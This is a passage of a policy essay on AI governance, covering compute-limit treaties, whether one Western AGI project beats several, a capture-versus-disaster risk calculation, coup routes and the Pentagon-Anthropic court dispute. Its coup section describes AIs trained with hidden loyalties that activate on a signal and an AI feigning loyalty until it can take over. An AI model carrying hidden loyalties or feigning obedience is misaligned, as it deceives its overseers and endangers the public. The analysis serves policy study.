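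Better algorithms could also make any limit on computing power obsolete. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman also accept that better algorithms, or a way to train one model across many scattered sites, would make control harder. So a treaty based on chips might work for years, but it couldn't last indefinitely unless it also slowed research.

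Arms control history offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to verify their 1972 agreements on nuclear missiles, and extensive inspections of each other's sites came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An AI agreement could also start with what is easiest to see. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a warning about activities that fit inside ordinary laboratories. Countries signed it in 1972 without a system of inspections, and the Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

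### Treaties to stop everyone

Some people want an agreement not to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the signatories.

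Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track advanced chips to enforce the cap. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

The treaty needs this ban on research because a limit on computing alone wouldn't last, but the ban is also the hardest part to enforce. Governments would have to watch scientists to enforce a ban on certain algorithms, not just send inspectors to count chips. The institute's researchers admit that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they believe the present course carries more. They also admit that it would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors a great deal, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks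 because they expect a race to be much worse. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent could reasonably disagree.

A treaty also needs a way to deal with a country that breaks it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. This resembles MAIM, except that governments would agree beforehand on what is forbidden, which should make an attack over a misunderstanding less likely. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary, because leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. That is too optimistic unless leaders on every side believe c is above the threshold and keep believing it. A new president, or a discovery that seemed to make AI easier to control, could lower one country's estimate. Trade penalties would help by making cheating less attractive even to a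 government that wasn't afraid.

The United States and China would eventually need other countries to accept the limits too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have competed with the largest American and Chinese companies, but cheaper methods would let more of them compete. Other countries would probably want access to useful AI in return for accepting the limits.

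The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage over the United States. That is a good argument against a unilateral halt, but not against a mutual one that each side can check. Unlike the American-led plans, a mutual halt would give China a chance to catch up with the United States at the permitted limit before anyone went further. The United States would therefore lose its lead, as the institute's researchers acknowledge. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification, and in November 2026 the United States, which had more to give up, also had a president who opposed global rules.

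## Whether one project is safer than several, and who would control it

Whether the United States races or holds back, it could have one AGI project or several. Aschenbrenner expected a single government-led project, partly because he thought only a state could protect it from spies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively concludes that one project would be worse than several. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader. In practice, "Western" means American, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first.

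A single project might make it less likely that people lose control of the AI, but more likely that those in charge use it against everyone else. The case for a single project therefore depends partly on whether those in charge can be trusted.

### What a merger would change

After a merger, American companies would no longer race each other. Davidson and Hadshar accept this but think the gain could be small, because teams inside one project might still compete and regulators could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also help safety by giving companies a motive to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and, if customers can tell the difference, sell safer products. A commenter on the essay pointed out that companies had since released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because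 they were more capable. The person who replied conceded the point but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better.

A single American project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. The case for pooling chips is stronger if China does it first, since Parrack estimates that a single American lab would then have little or no advantage in compute.

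One project might also be slow. A commenter compared it to fusion research, where supporters of one reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century. Others answered that progress in fusion had depended on better magnets and electronics. Davidson and Hadshar had treated slower progress mainly as a threat to the American lead, but it is an advantage for someone who thinks alignment needs more time.

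A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also employ more people than the labs it replaced, which would give spies more people to bribe. This would happen if, for example, the government replaced three labs of 100 people each with one project of 1,000.

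A commenter under Davidson and Hadshar's essay used made-up numbers to illustrate why one project might be safer from spies than several. Suppose spies have a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a single project. If they split their effort among three companies, their chance at each might fall to 33 per cent, but their chance of getting into at least one would be 70 per cent. The reply was that each project only has to be secure enough, and that the government could probably protect two to five projects against capable states. Parrack judges that American labs are not on course for such protection, but the companies' failure to achieve it by themselves doesn't show that the government could protect only one project.

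Davidson and Hadshar prefer several projects to one because a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, because several companies would have to share the president's attention. A law could require the project to share its models, but that law could later be repealed or ignored. A company that needs customers to survive has a more dependable reason to keep selling. A single project might still want the income, but it could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best one for itself.

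### How confident they are

Davidson and Hadshar say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good, though they aren't very confident that it would be bad. They say they could be wrong if only a merged project could be made secure, if regulation of separate companies would fail, or if China would respond less than they expect. They could also be wrong if someone can design a single project with checks strong enough to prevent a coup, but they haven't seen a convincing design.

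Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion also depends heavily on their view of alignment. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people who work on the problem do. A commenter observed that concentrated power matters only if people still control the AI, so anyone who expects people to lose control should care mostly about whether one project or several would be more careful. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a merger could still make matters worse by speeding up China's AI development.

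They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Another commenter, for example, opposed an American project in the near future because of who would appoint its leaders. The later exchange ends with the guess that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

### One bad apple or one good one

A commenter used Bostrom's urn to argue for fewer AGI projects, an argument the essay largely leaves out. Each project draws a ball, which may be an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The commenter thinks it is much easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, so an aligned AI can't make up for a misaligned one drawn three months later. On this view, the sensible policy is to draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully.

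The reply was that one responsible lab might keep everyone safe. It could find an alignment method and share it, show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or prove that careful development can be profitable. The commenter put the chance that each achievement would meaningfully change the risk, if it happened, at 75, 30 and 20 per cent respectively, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The other side expected responsible labs to matter more than irresponsible ones for the next few years, and accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

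A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. One project then gives a 5 per cent risk, while four give

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 19%

Now suppose that if the only project avoids disaster, there is a chance k that one person or faction captures it. Suppose also that capture is as bad as disaster and that nobody could capture four projects at once. The chance of a bad outcome from the single project is

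1 − 0.95(1 − k)

This is greater than 19 per cent when k is above about 14 per cent. If the alternative is two projects instead of four, the single project is worse when the capture risk is above 5 per cent.

The result depends on how bad capture would be. If capture were half as bad as disaster, k would have to exceed about 29 per cent, and if it were twice as bad, only 7 per cent. Capture might also be possible with four projects, because a president could gain control of all of them through the government that regulates them. A 10 per cent chance of that would raise the original threshold from 14 to about 23 per cent.

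Independence is the most doubtful assumption. AI companies use similar training methods, hire from each other and copy each other's ideas, so if one company's alignment method has a hidden flaw, the others' probably do too. In that case four projects are not much more dangerous than one. Competition may also make every project more careless, or shared safety research may make every project safer. The table keeps the single project's risk of disaster at 5 per cent and changes only the assumption about the four.

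| Assumption about the four projects | Chance that at least one causes disaster | Capture risk above which one project is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 19% | 14% |
| Racing raises the risk to 8% each | 28% | 25% |
| Shared research lowers it to 3% each | 11% | 7% |
| A flaw common to all accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points | 8% | 3% |

So the argument about bad apples strongly supports a single project if several projects would fail for separate reasons or if racing makes them reckless, but gives little support if they would all fail for the same reason. The calculation also leaves out timing and treats every disaster as irreparable. An aligned AI that arrives first might help people defend themselves against a later misaligned one.

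### How a small group could take power

The capture risk is hard to estimate because no one has yet used advanced AI to overthrow a government. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could make coups easier by doing the work of soldiers, officials and technicians. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from such people, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. The report describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup, which one group could combine.

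The first is a workforce loyal to one person. Amodei and Aschenbrenner worried about this mainly in armies, but it could also happen in a police force, a ministry or the AI project itself. Even without a plot, an agency might replace its staff with AI to save money and set the AI to follow the chain of command, which ends with one person. If that person later gave an illegal order, no staff would be left to object.

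The second is a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to training could make an AI that appears to serve its users while secretly serving a particular person or group. Its advice might slightly favour that person or group, or it might behave normally until it received a signal. Once AI builds the next generation of AI, it could pass the loyalty on to the new models, and companies and armies might adopt them without knowing about it.

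The third is exclusive access to the best systems. A few leaders could have much better help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design than anyone trying to stop them.

A single project makes all three routes easier, since there are fewer outside experts to find a hidden loyalty and no competitor with a similar model. But competition also gives a chief executive in a close race an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty. Having several companies also gives little protection against a head of state, who may command every system if they all supply AI to the armed forces.

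A coup by people could lead to a takeover by AI, so preventing the first could also make the second less likely. The plotters would have to trust AI with real power while removing the people who might have supervised it. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, they would already have removed most of the obstacles to its taking over.

### Safeguards for one project and for several

Each route calls for a different safeguard, and the best available one often depends on how many projects there are.

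| Danger | In a single project | With several projects |
|---|---|---|
| A workforce loyal to one person | AI that refuses unlawful orders, and a rule that no one person can change whom it obeys | The same, and government agencies that use different companies' AI to check each other |
| Hidden loyalties | Outside auditors with access to the training data, code and finished models | Audits, and rivals that test each other's models |
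| Exclusive access | The best models also go to Congress, the courts and independent experts | The leading company has to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best |

Forethought suggests taking the last of these further. The leading company might have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. That would limit its lead, but it would also put powerful models in more hands, with more chances of theft or misuse.

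One proposal would restrict a single project to the largest training runs and the safety tests, while more than five companies adapted its models and sold them to the public. The project could not advertise, lobby politicians or charge monopoly prices. These rules would limit its wealth and political influence but would do less to prevent exclusive access. Its staff would still have the most capable model before anyone else, and they would probably use AI agents in their own research.

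If there are several projects, a central body could approve each attempt to train a significantly more capable AI. A commenter replied that regulation this strict amounts to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar disagree, because they define centralisation as having only one project do the training. The difference matters because a corrupt regulator could stop everyone's AI or favour one company, but it would not have its own AI to use against its opponents.

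Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make a single project obey its checks and balances once it had enormous power. By then, courts and legislatures might be too slow or too weak to enforce them. If the project's AI had been trained from the start to refuse to help with a coup, its refusal would not depend on anyone outside the project acting in time. But someone has to decide which orders the AI should refuse, and in 2026 the American government and one of its AI suppliers went to court over a similar question.

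### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and in early March his department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

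Two courts then ruled on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August a judge in California struck down the broader measures against Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the military could still choose another supplier, but could not tell its contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic on the grounds that the company had refused its terms and criticised it in public.

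A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems under a separate law. The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

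Both sides had reasonable fears. An army can't safely depend on a tool that a private company might alter during a war, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to set military policy. But "any lawful use" gives limited protection when the government decides first what is lawful and the courts may take months to correct it. The case also exposes a problem with relying on AI refusals as a safeguard against coups, because a commander may struggle to tell an AI that refuses an order as unlawful from one that its supplier has sabotaged. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the refusals into law, so that they applied to every supplier and were set by elected representatives.

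The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is mixed evidence on whether one project is safer than several. Because Anthropic was independent, it could refuse publicly and sue the government, which a department of a national project could hardly have done. But the Pentagon could turn to other companies, so one company's refusal only prevents a use of AI if the rest refuse too. Competition helps keep any one supplier from dictating terms to the government, but it gives the public less protection against a domineering government.

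### Public ownership

Others want to settle control through ownership. In June, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few very rich men. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security and jobs.

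These ownership proposals differ in whether they transfer control. A fund that held a few per cent of OpenAI could share the company's profits with the public without deciding how anyone used its models. Nationalising the companies would give the government control of them. That would deal with unaccountable executives, but it would also remove the independent companies that can refuse a president, so it would need strong checks from Congress and the courts.

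Recent changes in Washington have strengthened the executive branch instead. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members will include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The government can therefore gain influence over AI without merging the companies. Davidson and Hadshar similarly say that centralisation isn't inevitable, since defence contracts and public-private partnerships already allow close government involvement. But this possibility also weakens their case for several projects, because companies directed by the same government may not be separate centres of power.

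### A mandate from whom?

If the safeguards worked, and voters, Congress and the courts fully controlled a single American project, Americans could be fairly confident that nobody would use it to rule them, but people elsewhere would not have that assurance. Only about 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States, and adding the other eight founding countries of MacAskill's international project would raise the share to about 9 per cent.

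A government can be democratic at home and still rule other people without their consent. By 1928, Britain had extended the vote to all adult women and men, but it continued to govern India, whose people elected no members of the British Parliament.

Accountability to voters could even make a dominant country less fair to outsiders. If the project brought enormous wealth, American voters might want to keep most of it. A president who did what they wanted would be acting democratically, but people in other countries would have no vote on the decision.

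How the project uses its power also matters. If it stopped a foreign laboratory from releasing an AI that might kill everyone, it could claim self-defence, which doesn't require the laboratory's consent. Deciding how much AI poorer countries may have, or who may use the resources of space, would be much closer to governing other countries. Plans for a single leading power tend to start with self-defence and then need this kind of control to keep rivals from catching up.

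If Aschenbrenner is right that a dictatorship would otherwise dominate, that could justify a democracy in taking the lead. But this justification rests on necessity, so it lasts only as long as the danger does. To have a mandate, the project would need the agreement of people outside it, for example through treaties their governments were free to refuse or votes on the decisions that affect them. Those people would also need a way to withdraw their agreement, but a project that could overpower every other country could ignore the withdrawal.
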